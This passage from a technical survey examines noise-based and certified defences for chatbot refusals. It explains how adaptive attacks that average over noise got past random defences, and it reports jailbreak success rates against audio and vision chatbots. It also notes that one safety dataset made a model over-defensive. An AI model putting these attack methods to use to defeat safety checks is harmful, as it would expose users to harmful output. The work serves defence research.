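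An attack on a smoothed model should target the refusal probability p. Salman and colleagues designed such an attack. It lowers the logarithm of the average probability over noisy copies, whereas a simpler attack would lower the average of the logarithms. If the model refuses with probability 0.01 on one noisy copy and 0.9 on another, cutting either probability to a tenth of its value lowers the average logarithm by the same amount. But cutting the first only lowers the average refusal probability from 0.455 to 0.4505, while cutting the second lowers it to 0.05. The simpler attack can therefore waste effort on copies where the model already rarely refuses.

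Noise is a more serious obstacle for an attacker who lacks the weights and sees only whether the model refused. Such an attacker can still estimate the slope of p by checking which noise patterns tend to coincide with refusals. But for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker needs roughly 240,000 answers before the signal in that estimate is as large as its error, even in the most favourable case, where the slope is as steep as the theorem allows and p is one half. Practical query attacks use searches that need fewer queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested versions of these attacks that sent each picture 5 or 10 times and averaged the outputs. Averaging weakened the random defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same, although adding noise to the network's internal features still gave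 some protection.

### Random defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping changes to the input within the limits set by each defence's designers.

One of the six defences resized each picture at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers had tested it with an attack that covered a small, fixed set of resizings, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and had dismissed an attack over the full range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence switched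 off random units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took one step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and again reduced the accuracy to zero.

Researchers responded by testing new defences with their own adaptive attacks, but this often wasn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single technique worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that an adaptive attack has to be fitted to each defence by hand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to recent language-model defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions got past most of them, including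 many whose original tests had reported almost no successful attacks.

Some random defences fail even against attacks that don't deliberately average over the noise. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five defences that others had broken by averaging, this time without the averaging. Ordinary attacks still succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time, provided they took enough steps and, in some cases, smaller ones. Against the random resizing defence, an ordinary attack succeeded with 200 gradient computations, while the averaging attack had used 30,000. An attack that takes hundreds of small steps, each with fresh noise, already averages over the noise.

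Averaging did matter for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, a level common in certification. Gao and colleagues attacked a smoothed image classifier that voted over 500 copies, trying to make it choose a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations per picture, the attack succeeded on 34.8% of pictures when it spent them on 1,000 single-draw steps, and on 40.3% when it spent them on 100 steps of ten draws each. So heavy Gaussian noise is a better defence than most of the random transformations that researchers had proposed, but the attack still got through on two pictures in five. (The changes were much larger than any certificate at that noise level covers, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem.)

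The reported accuracy of a defence can depend heavily on how many random draws the attacker averages over. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a random defence for image classifiers and tests it against attacks that use 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 draws to 20 halves the error in the attacker's gradient estimate. It lowered the defence's accuracy by about 6 points against the smallest changes to the image and by about 19 points against changes of 4/255 to 8/255 per pixel. At 8/255, accuracy fell 6.3 points between 10 draws and 20, so even 20 draws were probably too few to measure the defence's real accuracy.

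### Learning to ignore the noise

Gao and colleagues also give a reason to expect random defences to fail in general. Noise protects a model by making its output vary, but an operator wants the model to work well on noisy inputs, which requires its output to stay the same. A model that ignored the noise perfectly would respond to an attacker's altered picture just as it would without the noise.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the best rule is to classify each number by its sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, so it shifts the numbers as well as blurring them. The table applies their formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5.

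| System | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained on noisy numbers | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained classifier, vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column gives the measure that Gao and colleagues use, by which noise helps a little. Retraining the classifier then removes part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. The last column, which follows from the same formulas, shows that noise never increased the share of inputs that the classifier got right under attack. Noise seems to help in the third column only because that column leaves out the inputs that the noisy classifier got wrong before the attack.

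The same trade-off appeared in real image classifiers. When the defence applied several random transformations, training the network on transformed pictures raised its ordinary accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence added Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen label on a network that had not been trained on noisy pictures, but the attack worked much more often after such training.

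The untrained network resisted attacks partly because it no longer recognised what it was shown, which made it hard for an attacker to get a specific answer from it. Confusion can make a chatbot look safe in the same way. In Djanibekov and colleagues' test, garbled replies counted as blocked attacks.

A supporter of noise could answer that refusals could avoid the trade-off if the model responded consistently to unattacked inputs and erratically to attacked ones. The chatbots in *SpeechGuard* came close to this, but the attack on them stopped at the first input that worked. An averaging attack looks for inputs that work across most draws of the noise, and the model no longer responds erratically to those inputs.

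### Purification, where the randomness stays unpredictable

Diffusion purification, the approach behind the DiffPure defence that Qi and colleagues tested, is harder to judge. Its cleaning stage takes many small steps, each of which can add new randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) re-examines how much of the method's success against attacks depends on that randomness. The study computed attacks on the same pictures under different fixed random draws. The resulting changes to the pictures had an average correlation of only 0.08, so attacks fitted to different draws have little in common.

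Averaging over noise draws gave the attacker better gradients than using a single draw. However, the averaged direction was only slightly closer to the best direction for a new draw than the direction computed for some other single draw. The study therefore compares an averaging attack on purification to a transferred attack, which is computed on a different model from the target. The defender draws fresh noise after the attacker has finished, and no single change to a picture can suit every draw.

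This is an advantage for a system that runs once, and it counts against the claim that noise only hides weaknesses. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can send the same picture repeatedly.

A vote over many copies loses the advantage altogether, because its outcome hardly depends on the particular draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this point about classifiers that average over a random cleaning step. Each run is random, but the average is a fixed function of the picture, so the attacker has a fixed target. The paper adds that researchers should count an attack as successful only if it changes the average over enough draws, because one unlucky draw can make a sound defence look broken. The same caution applies to Peri and colleagues' 68.2%.

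### Sounds that survive noise they were not built for

In some recent attacks on chatbots that accept sound, the attacker did nothing to prepare for noise and it still failed to stop them. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes a white-box attack that alters a recording of an innocent question about the weather until the chatbot produces harmful text. The researchers then added noise to the finished recordings for 23 harmful topics, with these attack success rates:

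| Chatbot | No noise | Noise at 20 dB | Noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 69.6% | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3 billion parameters | 87.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 78.3% | 52.2% | 26.1% |

Each of the 23 recordings counts for more than four percentage points, so the differences for Phi-4 are only one recording in either direction. Noise did not protect Phi-4, but it stopped more than half of the attacks on the smaller Qwen model. In every case, it stopped a much smaller share of attacks than in *SpeechGuard*, where at most 2.5% of attacks still worked with noise at 24 or 30 dB, which is quieter than either level used here.

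The size of the attack probably explains much of the difference. Peri and colleagues' attacks were 60 dB below the speech, whereas this one could change any audio sample by up to a fifth of the maximum amplitude. Listeners could still make out the question about the weather, but the researchers acknowledge that the distortion may have been noticeable. An attacker who doesn't mind audible distortion can make a change large enough to survive ordinary noise.

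*GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller effect. Its attack computes one change to the spectrogram, limited to selected frequency bands, and reuses it for every request. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack succeeded on 92.3% of 104 test requests without noise and 91.4% with Gaussian noise, a difference of one request. Smoothing the signal locally reduced the rate to 56.7%. Two simpler attacks, which apply random edits to the recording, succeeded more often with noise, rising from 48.1% to 56.7% and from 49.0% to 62.5%.

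Djanibekov and colleagues had blocked at least 95.9% of a different set of attacks on the same chatbot by adding noise. The two experiments used different kinds of attack and may also have used different strengths of noise. A change fitted to one recording can exploit that recording's exact details, which noise destroys. The *GRM* attack had to work for 416 training requests at once, so it couldn't depend on the details of any of them. Averaging over many recordings probably made it robust to noise, much as averaging over the noise would have.

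There is less evidence of this kind for pictures. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Forbid Your Attention*, attacked Qwen2-VL to make it give a chosen wrong answer about a photograph. Random transformations of the picture reduced the attack's success rate only from 88.3% to 74.8%. In the same comparison, an older attack's success rate fell from 61.8% to 44.2%. Neither result concerns refusals, but they suggest that random changes to a picture don't reliably remove an attack either.

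Averaging seems to help attackers less when the input is text. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) randomly rewrote the texts given to a classifier, for example by swapping in synonyms. This undid more than half of the existing attacks, and attackers who averaged over the rewriting did little better than those who didn't. Words have no gradient for averaging to make less noisy, so it can only help an attacker compare candidate texts. A better search method might still succeed.

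### Telling masking from robustness

Athalye and colleagues list several checks that help show whether a defence withstood an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. Each check is based on something that must be true of any attack that works properly.

An attack's success rate should rise with its budget, the size of the change the attacker may make. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the best available attack can't get worse. When the measured rate stays flat or falls, the search has missed stronger attacks. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, the success rate on the smaller Qwen model was 87.0% with a limit of 0.2 per sample, 65.2% with 0.3 and 82.6% with 0.5. The model had no defence in this test, so the search must have missed successful changes at 0.3, where the true rate is at least 87.0%. Delattre and colleagues' attack on their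 smoothed filter barely improved when its image budget tripled, which is a similar warning sign.

An attacker who can change an image without limit should fool an image classifier 100% of the time, because they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This is less obvious for a chatbot that reads a harmful request as text, because the words stay the same whatever the picture shows, and there may be no picture that gets a well-trained model to answer. A success rate below 100% is therefore a weaker warning sign for refusals than for classifiers.

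White-box attacks should do better than attacks that use less information. If attacks transferred from another model, or random guessing, succeed more often, something is wrong with the gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack but 67% under attacks transferred from another model. A better white-box attack then reduced accuracy to 30%.

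The *SpeechGuard* results raise the same doubt. With noise at 30 dB, the attack did barely better than the noise alone, so the experiment mostly measured the chatbots' ordinary error rate rather than their resistance to attack.

The last check, which applies only to random defences, is that averaging over more draws should soon stop helping the attacker. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a random defence for image classifiers that passes. Averaging made the attack no stronger, 1,000 steps with ten restarts made little difference, and both transferred attacks and attacks without gradients were weaker than white-box ones. This defence adds its randomness to a network trained to be robust, so attackers have usable gradients and still often fail. A defence that doesn't pass at first can still be useful, as Gao and colleagues' smoothed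 classifier shows, but its designers need to keep adding draws until the attack's success rate levels off and report that rate.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not reveal every case of masking, and Tramèr and colleagues broke defences that their designers had tested carefully. Several practical noise-based chatbot defences, such as *SmoothGuard*, have not yet faced an adaptive attack, so there is little evidence to apply these checks to.

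### Why a certificate survives this criticism

Defenders of certified smoothing can accept nearly all of this, because the critics exempt certificates. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a plain-language account of their work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) find no evidence that random changes to the input stop white-box attackers, and name randomized smoothing as "the only exception". The theorem doesn't depend on gradients, so an attacker who estimates them perfectly gains nothing inside the certified radius.

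Gao and colleagues' example with single numbers shows how a certificate can be useful even when noise adds no robustness. An attacker would have to move an input of 0.8 by 0.8 to change its sign. With noise of standard deviation 1, the retrained classifier labels 78.8% of noisy copies positive, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.788), or 0.8. The vote is no harder to fool than the original rule, but counting labels tells the defender the exact distance to the nearest successful attack without a search for one. The radius is exact here because the boundary is flat.

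As a model learns to ignore noise and respond consistently, uncertified noise loses its effect as a defense, but a certificate gets larger because the model refuses more of the noisy copies of a harmful request.

Attackers can still target a certified system with changes larger than its certified radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes such changes hard for a person to see. The altered picture gets a valid-looking certificate for the wrong label. This is consistent with the original picture's certificate, which doesn't cover changes that large, but an operator who receives only the altered picture can't tell that this has happened. Researchers therefore need to test a certified refusal vote against changes beyond its radius, using the same averaging attacks as for any other noisy defence.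 Seferis and colleagues, who provide the main evidence for such votes, ran no averaging attacks.

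## How large the certified changes are beside those attackers use

An averaging attack can overturn a certified refusal only with a change larger than the certified radius, so a certificate's value depends on how large attackers' changes are. Researchers seldom put certified radii and attack sizes on the same scale. They state certificates in the ℓ2 norm, usually limit attacks on pictures by the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), and measure attacks on sound in decibels. The published settings are enough to convert between these scales, but the converted figures are calculated rather than measured.

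### Pictures

With a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies that all lead to a refusal, the certified radius is 1.6. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours, a common input size for open models, has 338,688 values. If an attacker moves every value by the same amount ε, the change has an ℓ2 norm of ε√338,688, or about 582ε. The norm reaches 1.6 when ε is 0.0027, or 0.7/255.

Ordinary picture files store colours in steps of 1/255, so an attacker who stayed within the radius could change only about half of the values by one step each. Using 100 copies takes far less computation but gives a radius of 0.75, which is a change of 0.33/255 per value when spread evenly.

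Attackers use much larger changes. Shifting every value in such a picture by 16/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of 36.5, about 23 times the radius. Qi and colleagues attacked smaller pictures, of 224 by 224 pixels, and limited the change in each value to 16/255 or one of two higher amounts. They also ran an attack with no limit. The table gives the largest ℓ2 norm that each limit allows, next to the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that had at least one toxic attribute.

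| Limit on each value | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Multiple of 1.6 | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 34.8% |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 15 | 53.6% |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 30 | 59.4% |
| 64/255 | 97.4 | 61 | 67.2% |
| No limit | 388 | 243 | 66.0% |

An attack may not change every value by the maximum allowed, so the actual norms were probably somewhat lower. But even an attack that changed only one value in a hundred, by 16/255, would have a norm of 2.4, which is outside the radius.

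Seferis and colleagues took their harmful requests from this work and concluded that their method defends "provably" against state-of-the-art attacks. The proof doesn't cover the attacks that Qi and colleagues reported. Even at 1.00, the highest noise level Seferis and colleagues tried, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2, far below 24.3.

To cover a change of 16/255 to every value with 10,000 unanimous votes, the operator would need a noise level of 7.6 for the smaller pictures and 11.4 for the larger ones. The whole range from black to full brightness is only 1. Running more copies can't make up for using less noise, because at a noise level of 0.5 the number of copies needed would have more than 500 digits, even for the smaller pictures.

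Some successful attacks are much smaller, though. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a white-box attack that starts from a picture of random pixels and adjusts it for up to 500 steps, stopping as soon as the model gives the chosen toxic output. It succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.86 for LLaVA and 3.91 for another open model, LLaMA Adapter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.6 would cover a typical attack on LLaVA, and a noise level of about 1.2 would be enough for LLaMA Adapter. (Other common pixel scales would make the changes smaller still.)

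So a certificate can cover changes large enough to break an undefended model. But these attacks were small because the models had no defence and the search stopped at the first success. An attacker who faces a vote can make a larger change, and has little reason to keep it small when the picture doesn't need to look innocent. The limits Qi and colleagues used are therefore a better guide to how large a change a certificate would have to cover.

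### Recordings

For sound, the comparison is easiest in decibels. Let S be the ℓ2 norm of the speech and d the number of audio samples. The noise has a total size of about σ√d, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 20 log₁₀(S/(σ√d)). The largest certified change has size σΦ⁻¹(p), so its signal-to-perturbation ratio is 20 log₁₀(S/(σΦ⁻¹(p))). Combining the two gives

certified signal-to-perturbation ratio = signal-to-noise ratio + 10 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀ Φ⁻¹(p).

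Five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second contain 80,000 samples, which makes the middle term 49 dB. With 10,000 unanimous votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2 and the last term is 10 dB. The largest certified change is therefore always 39 dB quieter than the noise:

| Noise, relative to the speech | Largest certified change, 100 copies | Largest certified change, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB below | 106 dB below | 99 dB below |
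| 48 dB below | 94 dB below | 87 dB below |
| 30 dB below | 76 dB below | 69 dB below |
| 24 dB below | 70 dB below | 63 dB below |
| Equally loud | 46 dB below | 39 dB below |
| 29 dB above | 17 dB below | 10 dB below |

The certificates in the top two rows cover only very small changes. Saving speech of ordinary loudness as a 16-bit file adds a rounding error about 80 dB below the speech, and even that is larger than any change these certificates allow.

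Noise at 24 dB gives a more useful result. The attacks that Peri and colleagues ran on undefended chatbots averaged between 62 and 68 dB below the speech, depending on the chatbot, so a certificate at 63 dB would cover many of them. As with pictures, the certificate is roughly large enough to cover attacks by someone who doesn't expect a defence.

The attack that allowed for the noise was 10 dB below the speech, and its amplitude was about 440 times that of the largest certified change. To certify a change that large, the operator would have to add noise 29 dB louder than the speech, or 28 times its amplitude. No chatbot could understand a request through that much noise, so any unanimous vote would come from confused replies. A more careful attacker might succeed with a quieter change, but even a change 50 dB quieter than this one would be outside the certificate.

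The gap is wider still for longer recordings: the 63 dB for five seconds becomes 71 dB for thirty.

### Why the radius does not keep up

The total size of the noise grows with √d, but its spread along the direction the attacker chooses stays at σ, so the certified radius doesn't grow with d.

An attacker has no such problem, because every part of the change can push towards compliance. If the attacker may move each value by up to ε, the largest possible change has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so each extra pixel gives the attacker more to work with. To guarantee a refusal against every change of this kind, the radius must be at least ε√d. The certified change per value is therefore

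ε = σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

A change of 2/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of 0.43 in a 32-by-32-pixel picture from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and 4.6 in a 336-by-336-pixel picture. An operator who wants the same protection per value needs about ten times as much noise for the larger picture.

### Whether another kind of noise could do better

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it is distributed the same way in every direction. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In early 2020, three groups independently found that for ℓ∞ no choice of noise gives a certified radius much larger than the Gaussian ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

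The simplest of the three arguments is from *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020). It applies when the defender draws the noise for each value independently from one symmetric, continuous distribution. If the base model decides only by the sum of the picture's d values, the noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation in the sum is only σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd, which exceeds the noise once ε is larger than about σ/√d, whatever the shape of the distribution.

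When there are only two labels, their general bound on the certified change per value is

ε ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

They prove a tighter bound for generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Gaussian noise, the more sharply peaked Laplace noise and, as a limiting case, uniform noise:

ε ≤ 4σ √(ln(1/(1 − p))) / √d.

For the larger image, with a noise level of 0.5 and p = 0.9993, the general bound is 5.9/255 and the tighter one is 2.4/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.7/255. Another noise distribution in the family might certify a change up to about three times as large, but that would still be far below 16/255.

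Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, certifies far smaller changes. Its bound is 2√3σ/d, or 0.0013/255 for this picture, even if the base model refuses every time. Other noise shapes don't seem to make up for this by causing fewer errors in the base model. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, changing the shape of the noise while keeping its standard deviation the same had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy.

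*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. Its result covers any noise distribution, provided the defender uses the same one for every input and wants a guarantee that holds for every possible base model. Such a guarantee requires the noisy copies to look almost the same before and after the attack, because otherwise some base model could distinguish them and answer differently.

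The noise must therefore be widely spread in every direction open to the attacker, and there are many such directions. With four values, an attacker limited to ε per value can use changes in the patterns (+ + + +), (+ − + −), (+ + − −) and (+ − − +), which are all at right angles to one another. Blum and colleagues show that with d values there are always at least d/2 such patterns, each with an ℓ2 norm of at least ε√(d/2). The noise must have a spread comparable to that length along each one. Adding up the directions by Pythagoras's theorem gives a minimum for the average variance per value:

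ε² d (1 − g) / (800 g²),

where g is the lead over the other label that triggers the guarantee. The required variance grows in direct proportion to d, so for large enough pictures the noise drowns out the content.

If an operator wants protection against changes of 16/255 to the larger picture whenever refusals lead by 75% to 25%, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to full brightness. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 54. The gap between these figures is wide, and Blum and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants. For a lead of 99.9% to 0.1%, the formula requires only 0.06. It establishes how the noise must grow with the size of the picture, but gives little indication of how much noise a model that almost always refuses would need.

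They also trained a classifier to test smoothing on CIFAR-10 against changes of only 2/255. They wanted to show that smoothing would struggle to certify 70% of the test images even when the images and changes were this small.

The most general of the three results, from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), allows the defender to use a different noise distribution for every input. It assumes that whenever the majority on the original input is large enough, the label survives every change up to ε. It also assumes that the noise leaves enough information in the picture that, for any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base model can still tell their noisy copies apart to a fixed degree.

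Under these assumptions, the certified ℓ∞ change can't exceed a constant times 1/√d, and the certified ℓ2 radius can't grow with d. Gaussian noise already achieves both rates, so another distribution could improve only the constant. Yang and colleagues don't give a value for the constant, so their theorem doesn't set a numerical limit for a particular picture.

### Real robustness beyond the certificate

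Supporters of certification can reply that a refusal may survive much larger changes than the theorem guarantees.

Part of the difference comes from testing a limited number of noisy copies. If a chatbot complied on only one noisy copy in a billion, its true radius at a noise level of 0.5 would be 3.0, but testing 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.6. The theorem also allows for the worst possible boundary between refusal and compliance, which Delattre and colleagues point out may be too pessimistic.

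However, spreading a change over every pixel is nearly the worst case even for ordinary models. Suppose the boundary is flat and each pixel's weight in the decision is drawn at random from a bell curve. An attacker with a fixed limit per value can then move towards the boundary by about 80% of the change's ℓ2 norm. The true limit per value would be 0.9/255 instead of 0.7/255.

Xia and colleagues made the closest measurements by attacking their smoothed image encoders directly. Nearly all the features withstood changes about four times the average certified radius, but only 2% to 5% withstood changes about 16 times the radius. The smallest attack that Qi and colleagues reported could be 15 times the radius of 1.6. A refusal might hold even after the features change a great deal, but these tests don't suggest that real robustness extends to attacks of that size.

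### Using more information about the model

All three 2020 results concern guarantees based only on how often each label appears. A defender who knows more about the base model can sometimes prove a larger radius. Yang and colleagues describe a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) that collects many more statistics about the model's outputs but takes about 100 times as long. If the same factor applied to LLaVA, the 38 seconds that Seferis and colleagues needed for 1,000 copies would become more than an hour.

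Delattre and colleagues suggest using a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. For a refusal certificate, the bound would have to cover the image encoder, the language model and the judge together, and be small enough to be useful.

Yang and colleagues also note that their theorem is for two labels and may apply less strongly when there are more. A refusal vote has only two labels, so this caveat does not weaken the theorem here.

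Delattre and colleagues' radii are among the largest for a multimodal safety system, but they come from a very low voting threshold and are still subject to the limits. Their average of 3.99 for changes to the image alone amounts to 1.7/255 per value in a 336 by 336 pixel image. With the same threshold and a noise level of 1.0, even a filter that flagged all 10,000 copies would be certified only up to 3.2/255.

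### Using fewer dimensions

The certified change per value is small because the picture has so many values, so the operator could shrink the picture before adding noise. Averaging each block of four by four pixels, for example, turns 336 by 336 pixels into 84 by 84. Changing every value in the original by ε still changes every value in the small picture by ε, but the ℓ2 norm of the change is a quarter as large. The same radius of 1.6 therefore covers a uniform change of 2.8/255 per value instead of 0.7/255.

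To cover 16/255 in this way, the operator would have to shrink the picture to about 14 by 14 pixels. The chatbot would receive a thumbnail with heavy noise added, and could hardly read a sign or recognise a face in it.

Shrinking the picture is consistent with the theorems. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the small picture is the same as adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the original and then averaging the pixels in each block, which removes most of the noise. The operator gets the larger radius that comes with more noise but loses fine detail.

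This also means that higher resolution doesn't by itself weaken the certificate. If a picture has twice as many pixels in each direction but shows nothing new, the system can tolerate twice the noise and certify the same change per value. The certified change per value shrinks when the model needs the extra detail that a higher resolution provides.

Shrinking the input can't close the gap for sound. With noise at 24 dB, raising the certified change from 63 dB below the speech to 10 dB below it would require nearly 200,000 times fewer dimensions, but a five-second recording has only 80,000 samples.

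### Ignoring the picture

Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the noisy copies still carry information about the picture. They point out that without this assumption, defenders could make the noise as wide as they liked, and the smoothed model would give practically the same answer for every picture. That would make an image classifier useless, but a chatbot can often tell from the words alone that it should refuse.

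An operator could use very heavy noise only when deciding whether to refuse, then use the original picture to answer any request that passes. At a noise level of 11.4, clipping would set about 96% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum, almost regardless of what the picture showed. If the chatbot still refused on all 10,000 noisy copies, the certificate would cover changes of up to 16/255 to every value.

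But then the noise serves little purpose, because the operator could remove the picture and check the words alone. That takes one run, and no change to the picture can affect the result. Neither method would catch a harmless sentence that becomes harmful next to a particular picture, or a harmless request paired with a picture computed to draw out a harmful answer. To catch those, the system has to process the picture, and the limits on smoothing apply again.

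## What the noise costs in accuracy, helpfulness and refusals

Heavier noise would bring the certified radius closer to the size of real attacks, but only if the model keeps refusing when its input images get noisier. In the formula for the radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), raising the noise level σ usually lowers the refusal probability p. Suppose a model refuses on 98% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, the radius is 0.51. If doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 lowers the refusal rate to 80%, Φ⁻¹(p) falls to 0.84 and the radius shrinks to 0.42.

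Doubling the noise would have enlarged the radius only if the model had still refused on more than about 85% of copies. A flat boundary between refusing and complying would produce that break-even rate. At a distance D from such a boundary, the refusal rate p equals Φ(D/σ), so the radius is D at every noise level σ. More noise enlarges the radius when the refusal rate falls less than a flat boundary would predict, or when votes are so close to unanimous that the number of copies limits the radius.

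Most of the votes that Seferis and colleagues counted seem to have been that close. But noise can also make a model less safe.

### Noise without an attacker

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, gave three open chatbots 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Each opening came with a harmless picture that had not been adversarially altered, either clean or with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. With noise, the share of toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.5.

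They repeated the test on four newer models with heavier noise:

| Model | Clean picture | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VL (3 billion) | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5 (8 billion) | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

Every model got worse, though Llama 3.2 barely did. Its refusals had also held up well in Seferis and colleagues' test. The heaviest noise here is only about half the 0.5 they used for most of their certificates. However, the damage may not keep growing with more noise. For MiniGPT-4, the damage peaked at 46.3% with σ = 0.20 and fell to 44.1% at σ = 0.29.

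Wang and colleagues count a toxic continuation as a successful attack, but producing one isn't the same as failing to refuse a harmful request. A model can continue a nasty sentence politely without refusing anything, and a model that curses under noise may still decline to explain how to commit a crime. The results show that noise can weaken safety training, but they don't measure the probability that a model refuses any harmful request.

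*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of refusal, using questions that a picture can't answer, such as why the elephants in a photograph have gathered by the water. The honest response is to say that the picture doesn't show the answer. Here too, Gaussian noise generally reduced refusals, in tests of five Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 such questions. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a noisy picture still shows enough for a model to answer as if it understood the scene. Lowering the contrast, which hides detail more evenly, had mixed effects.

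### Training the model on noisy pictures

One remedy is to train the model on noisy pictures, so that p stays high when the operator adds noise later. Wang and colleagues built a training set for this purpose, Robust-VLGuard, with 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. Half of the safety examples have a picture that matches the harmful text, and the rest have an unrelated photograph or no picture, because an attacker's picture often has nothing to do with the request. A stronger model rewrote the answers in the ordinary examples at greater length, because training on terse answers had made chatbots less useful.

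The training mostly adjusts the vision encoder and takes about three hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. It adds noise to 70% of the pictures, at levels from 0.01 to 0.15. The table compares the results with those of VLGuard, an older safety dataset. The score for ordinary tasks comes from MM-Vet, which tests skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing sums from a picture.

| Model | Toxic, clean picture | Toxic, noisy picture | Ordinary tasks, clean | Ordinary tasks, noisy |
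|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5% | 57.2% | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| with VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7% | 60.1% | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| with VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.1% | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| with VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | 17.5 | 17.6 |
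| with Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | 26.9 | 27.3 |

The InternVL2 results show why safety and usefulness should be measured together. VLGuard gave the model its lowest toxicity on clean pictures but lowered its score on ordinary tasks by 17 points, a result Wang and colleagues describe as over-defensive. Robust-VLGuard lowered that score by less than 4 points and kept most of the safety gain under noise.

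The two training sets differ in their examples as well as in the use of noise, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The gap between clean and noisy pictures is more direct evidence. After training on Robust-VLGuard, the gap almost disappeared for MiniGPT-4 and reversed slightly for LLaVA-1.5, but for InternVL2 it shrank only from 6.7 points to 4.6.

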